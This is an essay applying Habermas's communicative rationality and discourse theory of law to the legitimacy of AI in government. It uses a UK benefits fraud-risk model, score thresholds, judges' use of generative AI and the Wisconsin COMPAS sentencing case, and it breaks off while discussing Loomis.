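# Habermas's communicative rationality and the legitimacy of AI in public institutions

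## What is communicative rationality?

Communicative rationality is the capacity to reach agreement through reasons that other people can examine and reject, without force or deception. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas built a theory of society around it, and later a theory of law and democracy. He used it to argue that laws and official practices are legitimate only if the people subject to them could accept them in free and informed argument. This raises the question of whether courts and agencies can use artificial intelligence (AI) in ways that meet that standard.

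Habermas, born in 1929, taught philosophy and sociology in Frankfurt and for seven decades took part in German public controversies on subjects from the Nazi past to the European Union. He died in Starnberg, near Munich, on 14 March 2026, as Renn (2026) records in *Jürgen Habermas*, an obituary for the Max Planck Society.

### A refused payment

People in the United Kingdom who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance if they need money before their first payment. A program assesses these requests for fraud risk before the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the program is a supervised machine-learning classifier, which sorts new requests using patterns found in past requests with known outcomes. It gives each claimant a risk score, an estimate of how likely the request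 is to be fraudulent, and DWP staff review requests that score above a threshold, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* reports that the department paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The department's most senior official told MPs that over three years its agents rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high-risk, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Such refusals are therefore rare, and a person makes each one. Suppose that one of the 7,000 is a woman who has just lost her job. An agent rejects her request and tells her that it is high-risk, and she asks why.

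### Validity claims

According to Habermas, a speaker who wants to reach an understanding with someone vouches for three things, usually implicitly: that the statement is true, that it is right to say or do this here, and that the speaker means it. He calls these validity claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he derives the three from Karl Bühler's model of language, in which a speaker communicates with a hearer about something. Every utterance therefore relates to the world, the hearer and the speaker's own mind, and it can fail in any of these relations.

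The agent's answer, that DWP will not pay because the request is high-risk, can fail in each of these ways. It is false if requests like this one are rarely fraudulent. It is wrong if the department should not withhold money for that reason. It is insincere if the department is using the score to hide its real reason, such as a monthly target for refusals.

A speaker redeems a disputed validity claim by giving reasons that the other person can test. For the claim to truth, the agent could cite entries in the woman's file, the record of past cases and the model's error rate. That evidence would not redeem the claim to rightness. Even if the model were very accurate, she could object that a person who has done nothing wrong should not go without rent money because people with similar records committed fraud. To answer her, the department would have to defend a rule about how the state may treat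 people, and the model's accuracy would be only one part of that defence.

A speaker cannot redeem a claim to sincerity by argument. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the example of a son who professes to care deeply about his parents but never pays them any attention. His conduct is the evidence of whether he is sincere, and no argument can replace it. To judge the department's sincerity, the woman would likewise have to find out how it treats other claimants with similar scores.

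People usually cooperate without asking each other for reasons. In the interview *Kommunikative Vernunft* (2016), by Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas, Habermas describes this everyday cooperation as resting on a web of reasons that stays in the background as long as people find each other's claims credible. When someone rejects a claim, the reasons come into the open. Often a small repair is then enough. For example, an agent who has confused two claimants with the same surname can apologise and pay. If the disagreement outlasts such repairs, the parties have to argue about the disputed claim itself. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for this kind of argument, in which only reasons may decide the outcome.

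Critics have asked why there should be exactly three claims. The philosopher Andreas Dorschel pointed out that one can also reject an utterance for its volume or style, and the Stanford entry concludes that Habermas assumes the number more than he proves it. Joseph Heath questions the link between meaning and justification. Habermas holds that to understand an utterance is to know what reasons would make it acceptable, but the woman can understand the refusal without any idea of how the department would justify it. These are serious objections to a theory of meaning, but they matter less when the three claims are used as a list of ways an official answer can go wrong, because that list doesn't have to be complete.

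### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which people coordinate by seeking a shared understanding, from strategic action, in which they influence others to reach their own ends whether or not the others are convinced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* illustrates the difference with a snowed-in country road. Neighbours act communicatively when they talk the matter over, find that they all want the road clear and agree to take turns shovelling. A rich recluse acts strategically by ringing the mayor and hinting that a campaign donation depends on the snow being cleared. Both approaches get the road cleared, but the neighbours might have changed their plan on hearing a better one, whereas the recluse had a fixed goal before calling and was only looking for a way to achieve it.

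An agent who explains a refusal can be doing either. One agent gives the grounds and would reopen the file if the woman answered them well, while another recites the same sentences to get her off the line. The two might look the same in a transcript, because they differ in whether any reply from her could lead the agent to reconsider.

Habermas thought strategic action was secondary to communicative action, though not wrong in itself. Markets depend on it, since reaching a consensus on every purchase would be impractical. A lie works only because the hearer takes it for an honest statement, and from cases like this he argued that all strategic use of language depends on communicative use. Most commentators think the argument fails, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although several of them keep the distinction and Heath has offered a different argument for it. Critics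 have also objected that Habermas often describes strategic actors as selfish. This objection matters for public agencies, because a fraud team can act unselfishly to protect public money and still treat claimants purely as people to deter.

### The presuppositions of argument

Suppose now that the woman and the department do argue. Habermas holds that anyone who seriously tries to convince someone else already relies on certain rules. His list from 1983, which he borrowed from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, runs as follows:

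- Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
- Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs.
- Nobody may use coercion, inside the discussion or outside it, to stop a person from exercising these rights.

Later versions add that participants must mean what they say. Habermas finds these rules by looking for statements that undermine themselves when someone makes them, such as the philosopher G. E. Moore's example "It is raining but I don't believe it". An official would similarly undermine their own claim by announcing that reasons alone had settled a matter after security had removed everyone who objected. The rules govern arguing. Habermas does not present them as moral commandments, and in *Communicative Ethics* (Habermas, 1998) he insists that they do not by themselves oblige anyone to do anything outside the argument.

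No actual meeting satisfies these conditions. In the early 1970s Habermas called them together the "ideal speech situation", and many readers took the phrase as a blueprint for a perfect assembly. He came to regret it. In the interview with Krüger and colleagues, he called the phrase quite misleading because it turns presuppositions into a thing, and he complained that it distracts from the role these idealisations play in ordinary life. He gave the example of voting, arguing that people would not go to the polls unless they supposed that every vote counts. When experience keeps contradicting this supposition, he said, some stay at home and others turn to populists.

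The presuppositions therefore serve as a standard for criticism. Nobody can certify that a discussion was fully open and free of pressure, but people can discover that it was not, and then they have grounds to doubt what looked like agreement. If the department will not tell the woman which facts raised her score, she cannot question them. If she fears that a complaint will delay her first regular payment, fear rather than the better reason is keeping her quiet.

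### The discourse principle

The woman and the department would mostly be arguing about a rule. According to Habermas's discourse principle, a norm such as this rule is valid only if everyone possibly affected could agree to it in rational discourse. The 1983 version was a principle of morality and referred to norms that "meet (or could meet)" with everyone's approval. In 1992 he extended the principle to norms of action in general, including legal ones, and referred only to norms that everyone possibly affected could agree to.

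Habermas's test for a rule is whether the people it affects could agree to it, on the strength of the reasons for it, if they had the facts, were free to question them and had nothing to fear from refusing. If the test were whether people actually agreed, a department could validate its fraud model with a tick-box on the claim form, and a single objector could block any rule. Habermas distinguishes agreement in this sense from a contract, which each party enters for its own advantage. A claimant who ticks the box because the rent is due has at most made a contract.

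The rule in the woman's case is roughly that DWP may refuse an advance when a model finds the request similar to past fraud and an agent agrees after review. It affects honest and dishonest claimants, staff, and the taxpayers who fund the scheme. An honest claimant might well accept the rule if mistakes were few, the review took a day and she could answer the suspicion. She would have good reason to reject it if the mistakes fell mostly on people of one nationality. The discourse principle does not settle which situation is the real one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes, the principle mainly shows which norms are invalid. Habermas also left it to citizens to test norms this way. He rebuked the American philosopher John Rawls for supposing that a theorist could design the norms of a good society and then measure real societies against them.

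Agreement plays a different role for facts than for norms. Whether the woman lied on her form does not depend on how many people agree that she did, so their agreement is at best a sign of the truth. In Habermas's view, however, agreement reached in discourse helps to make a moral norm worthy of recognition. A panel of citizens could therefore help to make a rule about fraud checks right by agreeing to it in discourse, whereas agreeing on a score would not make it any more accurate.

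The word "could" is a weakness, however, because somebody has to judge what absent people could accept, and an official working alone may conclude that they could accept whatever the official already prefers. For moral norms, Habermas replies that the argument has to actually take place, with the people affected. Yet nobody can assemble all of them, so he allows participants to speak on behalf of the absent, and "all affected" may include the unborn. Critics answer that a real discussion that depends so much on imagination has little advantage over one person's careful reflection. That seems right in principle, but in practice an official who never hears from claimants will often not know what they would object to, and reflection does not supply that information.

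### Lifeworld and system

A possible objection is that a benefits office is the wrong place for the woman to argue, because it carries out decisions that politicians have already made. On this view, she either qualifies or does not, and an open-ended debate at the counter would not help the people queuing behind her.

Habermas distinguishes between the lifeworld and the system. The lifeworld is the stock of shared understandings that everyday communication relies on, such as what a promise is, what counts as rude, and what neighbours owe each other. People grow up into it and rarely notice it until some part of it fails. The system consists of the economy and the state administration, where money and power coordinate what people do without their having to reach an understanding each time. A shopper can buy bread without persuading the baker, and an official can decide a claim without persuading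 the claimant. Habermas thinks modern societies are too large and complicated to manage without this kind of coordination.

This relief depends on people deciding somewhere, through argument, which matters to hand over to markets and offices and on what terms. The agent may decline to debate the fraud rule with the woman only because she and others could debate it elsewhere. Habermas's later theory of law describes this path from public discussion to official action. He also warned that money and power can spread into areas of life that depend on mutual understanding, which he called the colonisation of the lifeworld.

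The sociologist Hans Joas objected that every sphere of action contains many types of action. In a benefits office, for example, caseworkers explain and sympathise, and a claimant sometimes changes a caseworker's mind. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore recommends reading lifeworld and system as two aspects of social life rather than as separate places. On that reading, the same office can have more or less of each.

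### Two senses of legitimacy

When a public office turns people down, most do not argue. They let the matter go or borrow money from family. Whether their silence is evidence that the office is legitimate depends on what one means by legitimacy.

In the sociological sense, an institution is legitimate when people believe it is rightful, or at least go along with it. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, with whom Habermas argued for years, took an extreme version of this view, in which legitimacy is only citizens' acquiescence, without any particular motive, in an administration's binding decisions. Habermas rejected this view. The Heritage Foundation's *Morality and Modernity*, a critical essay on his theory of justice, quotes his definition of legitimacy as "a political order's worthiness to be recognized". In this normative sense, people can be wrong about whether an order is legitimate.

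From here on, legitimacy means rightfulness, and perceived legitimacy means the belief in it. A similar distinction applies to particular practices. A practice has social acceptance if people approve of it or put up with it, and rational acceptability if it can be supported by reasons that those affected could accept in discourse. A survey can measure social acceptance. If nine in ten claimants told an interviewer that they were content with the fraud model, DWP would know something useful about its acceptance. To learn about its acceptability, DWP would also have to ask what the nine knew about the model and why the tenth objected to it.

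### Three kinds of public AI

Public agencies use other kinds of software besides the advances model, and the explanation an agency can give someone who asks "why?" depends a good deal on the kind it uses.

Fixed-rule automation applies conditions that people have written in advance, such as refusing a claim if declared savings exceed the limit. Some would not call this AI, but agencies use it for the same purposes. DWP also runs data-matching tools, which according to Counsel highlight discrepancies between the department's records and those of other government agencies. A simple comparison like this can run on fixed rules. In principle, the person affected can get a complete explanation, made up of the rule and the fact that triggered it, and can dispute either one, for example by arguing that the savings figure is out of date or that the limit is unfair.

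Nobody writes the rule behind a risk score. *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, published by the British legal charity Public Law Project when DWP was still trialling its fraud-detection algorithm, describes software that predicts fraud from historical data "without being explicitly programmed by a human". If the woman asks why, the answer is that her request resembles others that proved fraudulent. That is evidence about a group, and she may be an exception. People still choose the score above which a claim is reviewed and what happens to the claimant's money in the meantime. Those choices raise claims to rightness in the ordinary way, and somebody at the department can be asked to defend them.

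A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, has learned from large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. An agency could use one to draft refusal letters or reply to claimants at any hour. Unlike a bare number, its output is worded as a reason: the department refused *because* of this or that. The claimant cannot tell from the wording whether that reason actually led to the decision or only reads well.

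A single refusal can involve all of this software. A score flags the request, a fixed rule freezes the payment until an agent reviews it, and an LLM writes the letter. The woman's one question is then directed at several parts of the process, and the letter she receives may come from the part that had the least to do with the decision.

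## How does public discussion make law legitimate?

The agent who declines to argue about the fraud rule relies on a law that parliament passed and on rules that officials wrote under it. If the claimant keeps asking, her question becomes why she should accept the law and the rules. In *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German in 1992, Habermas answers that laws get their legitimacy from public discussion, and that officials act legitimately only while their power comes from such laws.

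Baxter's book *Habermas* divides the argument into two parts. Habermas first works out what modern legal orders presuppose in claiming legitimacy, then asks whether large, complicated societies can satisfy those presuppositions. Both parts have drawn heavy criticism.

### Force and validity

A driver who thinks a speed limit is absurd still gets fined for breaking it. States enforce law on people who disagree with it, and people may comply only to avoid the penalty. Habermas calls this side of law its facticity. Lawmakers and judges also claim that law deserves obedience, a claim that a robber with a gun doesn't make. Habermas calls this side its validity. Modern law has to combine the two. People may calculate what they can get away with inside its limits, but, as García Jaramillo (2026) stresses in *Habermas*, a jurisprudential obituary, they must also be able to obey out of respect for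 the law.

Habermas also has a sociological reason for linking force and validity. As Bohman (1994) explains in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, Habermas holds that threats alone cannot secure even average compliance. That may be true, but people's belief that their laws are legitimate would be enough to secure compliance, and most of Habermas's book is about what could make that belief correct.

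Earlier rulers could justify their laws by appealing to God, nature or inherited custom. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas thinks these justifications no longer work because citizens of one country hold different faiths or none, and everyone can see that fallible people make law and change it. A benefit rule that passed last year and may soon be repealed does not look like part of the natural order. Habermas concludes that only the way people make law can now justify obeying it.

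### Why morality is not enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers, including Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, hold in some form that law gets its legitimacy from morality. Habermas thinks morality cannot provide it, because few norms pass the moral test and those that do leave a great deal open. Nearly everyone may agree that a society should help people who cannot pay their rent, but that agreement does not settle how much they get, which office pays them or what happens to someone who lies on the form. It also will not make a reluctant taxpayer contribute.

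He therefore gives the discourse principle one form for morality and another for law. Under the universalisation principle, a moral norm is valid only if everyone concerned could freely accept how its general observance would foreseeably affect each person's interests and values. Under the democratic principle, a statute can count as legitimate only if it can "meet with the assent of all citizens" in a lawmaking discussion that is itself organised by law.

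The moral test covers everyone a norm concerns, anywhere, and allows only reasons that count equally for all of them. The democratic test covers the members of one legal community, who may use a much wider range of reasons. They can ask what works, what is fair and what sort of country they want to live in, and they can strike a fair bargain where their interests simply conflict. Bohman's example is the American health-care debate of the early 1990s, in which questions of efficiency, fairness and cultural values were almost inseparable. Nobody could show that repaying a benefit advance over twelve months rather than eighteen is morally required, but a parliament can make either period legitimate law.

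Requiring "the assent of all citizens" is demanding, since real parliaments decide by majority, and it is unclear how much agreement the phrase calls for. Habermas also says that legitimate law must not contradict basic moral principles. The philosopher Gordon Finlayson has objected that morality then seems to limit law from outside, even though Habermas insists that democratic procedure is the sole source of law's legitimacy. Habermas answers that morality enters law from within, through the basic rights in a constitution. This answer helps only if he can explain where those rights come from without borrowing them from morality.

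### Rights and self-government

Habermas thinks rights and democracy cannot exist without each other, so he gives neither priority. They often look like rivals because a right such as privacy protects a person against what a majority wants. Liberals have usually put such rights first, while the republican tradition has put collective self-government first.

Self-government needs private rights because people cannot argue freely about a law if they could lose their homes for speaking up. Private rights also let people stay out of the argument, so a claimant does not have to give her neighbours reasons for how she lives. In *Habermas's Case for Democracy*, published in Logos, the philosopher Kenneth Baynes describes private autonomy, in Habermas's sense, as partly a right to say no and to be free of the obligations that come with communicative action.

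Private rights also depend on public discussion, though this is less obvious. Baynes argues that these rights are close to empty until citizens give them content. Everyone may have a right to equal treatment, for example, but somebody has to decide which cases are equal. Habermas gives the example of special rules on pregnancy and childcare, which legislators introduced to compensate women for disadvantages at work. Some of those rules raised the risk that women would lose their jobs. In his view, nobody could have specified the right protections until women themselves had argued in public about which differences mattered. A fraud check raises the same problem, because the right to equal treatment does not settle whether a department may treat someone with no benefit history differently from someone with ten years of records.

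Habermas wanted to show more than this mutual dependence, and tried to derive a system of rights from the discourse principle and the form of modern law. He starts from the claim that people in complex societies have no realistic alternative to law for regulating their life together. Law treats them as holders of rights, so to make it as free equals they must grant one another equal liberties, membership in the legal community and access to legal protection. To make law at all, they need equal rights to take part in politics. To use any of these rights, they need tolerable living conditions, which a benefit such as Universal Credit would help provide. He calls the rights "unsaturated placeholders", which each community has to fill in for itself.

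The political philosopher Joshua Cohen objected that nothing as rich as this list of liberties follows from the discourse principle and the legal form. Baxter similarly thinks the principle cannot support everything Habermas tries to derive from it. Defenders reply that "legal form" means more than the bare rule of law and includes many features of a modern constitutional state. But the more equal freedom one builds into the definition of modern law, the less impressive it is to derive equal freedom from that definition. The derivation is probably the weakest part of the book. The claim that rights and self-government depend on each other does not require it, however, and a reader who thinks that rights come from morality can still accept that citizens have to work out together what those rights require.

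### From public debate to administration

Citizens of a large state never meet to write its laws. García Jaramillo explains that in Habermas's theory they can still see themselves as the law's authors, as well as people bound by it, because they have taken part in lawmaking indirectly.

The process begins in the informal public sphere, which includes conversations, newspapers, charities, churches and campaigns. Habermas (2022) places it between civil society and the political system. Nobody there can issue a binding decision, and nobody controls the agenda, which helps people notice problems. Suppose that several claimants tell an advice charity that their payments have stopped without explanation. The charity collects cases, a newspaper prints some of them, and listeners argue about it on the radio. Eventually a member of parliament questions the minister. The matter then passes to bodies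 that can make binding decisions under rules about evidence, debate and voting. If parliament amends the law, the department has to change what it does.

Along this route, Habermas distinguishes communicative power, which arises when citizens form a shared will in discussions where they could have dissented, from administrative power, the state's capacity to carry out and enforce decisions. Citizens may agree that claimants deserve an explanation, but they need a department to send the letters, and the department has no authority of its own to decide what claimants deserve. Law connects the two kinds of power by turning what citizens have agreed on into instructions that officials must follow. Habermas compares the openings through which public opinion reaches the institutions to sluices, and constitutional courts have the job of keeping them open.

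In *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy*, Flynn finds a crucial ambiguity in how Habermas uses the term "communicative power". Readers disagree about whether this power comes from citizens at large or only from a legislature that has taken up their views. On the first reading, a well-informed public campaign already has some authority over a department, while on the second it has none until parliament acts.

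On either reading, administrative power has to stay tied to communicative power. An official may withhold someone's money only because citizens, through law, have authorised officials to do so. If a department writes the rule first and then tries to win the public over, power flows from the administration to the public instead of the other way round. People may well comply, but the department cannot tell them that the rule is in any sense their own. Habermas argued in the 1970s that administrations cannot invent justifications at will, because they depend on reasons that people in the culture already find convincing. He also thinks that power flowing from the administration to the public is unstable, which is harder to believe, since many departments have run for decades on rules that hardly anyone debated.

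On Baynes's reading, public discussion lets citizens presume that a decision is reasonable until someone shows otherwise, provided that people have been able to raise the relevant objections and those objections could have changed the decision. Participation matters because it brings out reasons, and the number of participants does not itself confer legitimacy. A consultation on a fraud model would add no legitimacy, even if it drew 100,000 replies, if the department had already signed the contract and closed the question.

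### The chain behind a risk score

Suppose a benefits department uses a fraud model much like the one for Universal Credit advances, but built by a company under contract. Six links connect parliament to the claimant: a statute, an agency rule, a procurement contract, training data, a decision threshold and the individual decision.

Parliament passes an act that allows the department to pay advances to people in need and requires it to take reasonable steps against fraud. Members debated whether poor households should get money early and how far the state should go in checking them, but they did not discuss software. The department then writes a rule that delays payment on any request the model flags until staff have reviewed it. Under this rule, honest claimants wait longer for their money when the model flags them by mistake. If the department had chosen to pay at once and recover the money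 later, taxpayers would have paid for fraud that the review caught too late.

Next the department negotiates with the company. Bargaining over the price raises no difficulty, but they may also agree that the company earns more for each fraud it detects, with no penalty for delaying honest people, or that the model's workings are a trade secret. The secrecy clause does more damage from Habermas's point of view, because it keeps out of public discussion the reasons that a claimant or a member of parliament would need in order to object to anything that happens afterwards.

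The company trains the model on old requests, each labelled as fraudulent or not. Someone had to choose the evidence required for a fraud label, which could be a conviction, a confession or only an investigator's suspicion. If investigators used to check people of one nationality more closely, they will have found more fraud among them, and the model will give similar people higher scores. The department may present those scores as facts about claimants, though they partly reflect whom its investigators chose to check.

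The threshold is where the choice of values is easiest to write down. Let *p* be the probability that a request is fraudulent, *H* the harm of holding up an honest claimant and *F* the harm of paying a fraudulent one. To keep things simple, assume that the review always finds the truth. Holding the request then does less expected harm than paying it when (1 − *p*) × *H* is smaller than *p* × *F*, which is to say when

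*p* > *H* / (*H* + *F*).

If the department considers the two harms equally bad, it should hold requests with a probability of fraud above 0.5. If it considers a fraudulent payment nine times as bad as a delay to an honest person, the threshold drops to 0.1, and nine in ten claimants who score exactly 0.1 are honest. The department can use past cases to help estimate *p*, but it cannot learn from any amount of data how bad a fortnight without rent money is compared with a loss of public funds. It may never make this comparison explicitly. If the fraud team can review 200 requests a day, a manager may simply set the threshold that produces 200, so the staffing budget determines the ratio of *H* to *F*.

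Finally an agent opens the file and has to decide how much remaining doubt justifies a refusal. Two agents with the same evidence may differ, and an agent who is behind on her caseload may lean towards the score. (Whether a sound general rule fits a particular case calls for a separate kind of argument.)

At every link after the statute, then, someone can make a choice of values that parliament never discussed. Parliament need not discuss every choice, and Habermas's distinction between kinds of reasons helps identify which ones it can leave to others. When the goal is given and the only question is which means will achieve it, officials and engineers can decide among themselves, as when the company chooses a programming language. But Habermas also holds that people may always object that a proposed means is unfair, and that those who proposed it then owe a reply. The choice of a threshold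 shifts hardship from taxpayers to claimants, so it is not only a question of means, even if it looks like one. The department therefore needs authority for it from public discussion, and a statute that says only "reasonable steps" gives very little.

### Is the modern state too complex for this?

An experienced civil servant might call this hopeless, because a department makes thousands of such choices a year and parliament has time for perhaps a dozen. Turner and Mazur (2025) write in *Debating Weber and Kelsen in the 21st Century* that governing has become increasingly separate from electoral, deliberative and legislative politics, and that decades of discussion about deliberative democracy have largely ignored this. Luhmann went further and denied that reasons from civil society direct political decisions at all. He thought modern society has no centre from which anyone could steer it.

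Habermas grants much of this. In *Between Facts and Norms* he borrows a thought experiment from the sociologist Bernhard Peters, who imagined a society that ran entirely on free discussion and then added the constraints that real societies face. Information costs money, decisions take time, people differ in expertise, and the public can attend to only a few things at once. Each constraint forces some departure from the ideal. Habermas concludes that democratic procedure is "embedded in contexts it cannot itself regulate", so democracy cannot be a model for organising society as a whole.

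Habermas replies that legitimacy requires institutions that can decide on time and that stay open to an unrestricted public sphere. It does not require citizens to run the administration. Much of the time the public has little direct influence, but occasionally it mobilises and has a good deal. He also argues, against Luhmann, that law connects to ordinary language. Economists, engineers and officials may each have a specialised vocabulary, but a statute has to make sense to the people who must obey it, so they can argue about it.

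Some of Habermas's sympathisers think this concedes too much. Bohman complains that citizens in this model only form opinions while institutions make the decisions, and that steering an administration falls short of ruling it. He would give decision-making power back to majorities that have deliberated. William Scheuerman thinks the book marks a "realistic" and conservative turn, after which civil society has only indirect influence. He also objects that Habermas never says which institutions turn communicative power into administrative power, or how. The six links above support this second objection, because it is hard to say where public discussion is supposed to enter between an act of parliament and a threshold.

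Habermas's model also depends on the condition of the public sphere. In one of his last essays, he wrote that there must be a "recognizable connection" between what citizens say in public and what governments do. Baynes warns in Logos that the core of the model collapses if the owners of digital platforms, rather than a flow of critical information, shape public opinion. Habermas knew of this danger but remained more hopeful than many of his critics.

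For the fraud model, however, the objection from complexity is weaker than it seems, because the choices of value are simple even though the statistics are complicated. Most people could form a view on how many honest claimants should wait so that the department can stop one fraud, or on whether an investigator's suspicion should count as proof. They don't, mainly because nobody has told them that anyone is deciding these things. Attention is still limited, and a parliament with hundreds of models to oversee could not debate each one. But it could require every department to publish, in plain language, the ratio of harms behind its threshold and who chose it. Claimants, charities and journalists could then identify the models worth debating.

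## What does the theory require of a court's judgment?

Suppose the claimant takes the department to court for refusing her the advance. She thinks parliament should never have allowed fraud checks on people who need rent money. The judge will tell her that this is a matter for parliament. The act requires reasonable steps against fraud, and the court has to decide only whether refusing her was one of them.

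Habermas thinks courts are right to confine themselves in this way. He took the argument from Klaus Günther, a legal philosopher who worked with him in Frankfurt and published *The Sense of Appropriateness* in German in 1988.

### Justifying a rule and applying it

People who argue about whether a norm is valid would ideally know every situation in which it will ever apply. Since nobody does, Günther asks them to consider only the circumstances they can foresee. Real cases will include circumstances they did not foresee, and dealing with those takes a separate kind of argument, which he calls application discourse. Its participants consider all the relevant features of a particular case and ask which valid norm fits it.

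His example is a person who has promised to go to Smith's party and then hears that a close friend, Jones, is seriously ill and needs help. The rules about keeping promises and helping friends are both valid. Someone who considers only the promise follows a valid rule but does the wrong thing, because they ignore a relevant fact, Jones's illness. Staying with Jones does not show that the rule about keeping promises is invalid.

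The same could happen in the claimant's case. Suppose the model gave her a high score partly because she had opened her bank account only a week before applying. She tells the court that she had just left a violent partner who controlled their joint account. A judge who notes the date of the new account but ignores her reason for opening it has considered only part of her case. The judge can correct this by considering that reason, without asking whether parliament should have authorised fraud checks at all.

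Habermas keeps that larger question out of court for a democratic reason. Judges have to work with the reasons that elected legislators have already put into the law. If they reopened a statute whenever they found it unwise, a few officials would replace the citizens as its authors. When constitutional courts strike down statutes, Habermas sees them as applying the constitution. Sprague-Rice (2019) argues in *A Critical Analysis of Habermas's Qualified Defense of Strong Judicial Review* that this defence of judicial review fits badly with the rest of the theory, because other workable arrangements would give public opinion more influence over what a constitution means.

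Robert Alexy, from whom Habermas borrowed his rules of argument, doubts that anyone can keep justification and application apart. If a rule counts a new bank account against an applicant, and a judge finds for a woman who opened hers to get away from an abusive partner, the judge has in effect written an exception into the rule. Courts have to treat like cases alike, so the exception will also cover the next applicant in her position, and someone has to justify it. Alexy seems right about this, but the distinction still limits what is open to question. The judge has to defend the exception, and takes the statute and the rest of the law as given while doing so.

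### Is legal argument a special case?

In *A Theory of Legal Argumentation* (1978), Alexy argues that legal argument is a special case of general practical discourse, meaning argument about what people ought to do. It belongs to that discourse because lawyers also argue about what someone ought to do and claim that their conclusions are correct. It is a special case because statutes, precedents, legal scholarship and rules of procedure constrain lawyers' arguments, and they claim only that a conclusion is correct within the legal order in force.

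*Discourse Ethics as a Basis of the Application of Law* (Wojciechowski, 2010) sets out a similar model of judging. The parties argue as equals under the rules of procedure, and the judge's authoritative ruling often replaces consensus. Once the ruling has legal force, it closes an argument that might otherwise never end.

Habermas accepts much of this, with reservations. A barrister wants to win and need not volunteer facts that hurt her client, so she is hardly engaged in a cooperative search for the right answer. Habermas concludes that the parties may act strategically so long as what they say helps the judge reach an impartial view. He also points out that if a judge flawlessly applies an unjust statute, the judgment is correct within the legal order but can be no more rational than the legislation behind it.

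His main objection is that the thesis makes legal argument look like moral argument with some restrictions added, whereas statutes also contain compromises and policy choices that nobody could derive from morality. Alexy replied that general practical discourse had always included pragmatic and ethical reasons alongside moral ones. If so, this objection is largely answered. The two still agree on a good deal. Alexy (1996), in *Jurgen Habermas's Theory of Legal Discourse*, holds that positive law needs discourse theory for legality to amount to legitimacy.

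Habermas and Alexy disagree more deeply about rights. Alexy treats constitutional rights as principles that courts should realise as far as possible and weigh against one another. Habermas fears that a right then becomes one value among many, and that judges will trade it away with no rational standard for weighing it. Alexy answers that judges can give reasons for the weight they assign, and that others can criticise those reasons. The dispute matters for AI because courts mostly adopt AI to save time. If Habermas is right, a court cannot make up for denying one claimant a hearing by deciding other people's cases faster.

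### What a judgment needs

Whichever of them is right about classification, a judgment has to meet much the same requirements:

- The parties can see the evidence and answer it before the judge decides.
- The judge considers every relevant feature of the case, including any that the legislature did not foresee.
- The judge gives reasons that connect the outcome to valid law.
- Another court can examine those reasons and change the outcome.

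Each requirement depends on the others. The judge learns about the violent partner only because the claimant had a chance to speak, and an appeal court can tell that the judge overlooked her story only by comparing a record of it with a reasoned judgment.

Many judges already use AI. Researchers at Northwestern University wrote to 502 randomly chosen US federal judges in late 2025, and more than 60% of the 112 who replied had used generative AI in their judicial work, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI* (2026). Fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower. "Using AI" also covers everything from transcribing a hearing to deciding who wins, and these uses affect different requirements of the theory.

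### Transcription and research

Transcription affects the hearing and the appeal, even though it looks like clerical work. If software mishears a witness with a strong accent, the judge may rely on words the witness never said, and an appeal court that reads only the transcript will repeat the mistake. Courts can deal with this easily by keeping the recording and letting the parties correct the text.

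Using AI for legal research mainly affects a judgment's link to valid law, since a judge may rely on a precedent the software invented or miss one it failed to find. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report an experiment with 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, some of whom received access to JudgeGPT, an assistant built on the country's statutes and rulings. Judges used it mostly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. Those who were also trained to use it asked fewer open-ended legal questions, where answers are hard to check, and more often had it improve or summarise text. The researchers estimate that a district with a typical share of these trained judges resolved 6.3% more cases a year, while appeals fell slightly. Fewer appeals are encouraging, but they are mainly evidence of social acceptance, since losing parties may have found the judgments either better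 reasoned or only better written.

Some judges also ask a model what words mean. Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?*, mentions an American judge who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", a phrase on which part of a robbery case depended. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), changing the format of such a question can lead a model to wildly different conclusions. A party who doesn't know how the judge worded the question cannot show that a different wording would have changed the answer.

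Summaries carry a less obvious risk because they always leave things out. In the journal Judicature, a judge describes an interest in testing generative AI on summaries of evidence and draft findings of fact. A 300-page file might mention the claimant's violent partner in only two lines, but those lines make her case an exception. If the summary omits them, a judge who reads only the summary would apply the rule to her in good faith and get it wrong.

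### A risk score the defendant could not inspect

The pre-sentence report on Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. COMPAS rated him a high risk on every scale, including violent offending, and the trial court relied on the assessment along with other considerations, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). He received six years for attempting to flee the police, according to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*. The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, regarded its method of calculating the scores as a trade secret and would not disclose it.

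Loomis appealed. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether such scores violate a defendant's right to due process, either because he cannot challenge their scientific validity or because the program takes gender into account. All seven judges upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the entries from his criminal record. They held that judges may consider a score if they observe certain "limitations and cautions". Reports must warn that the method is proprietary and that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and the score must not determine the sentence.

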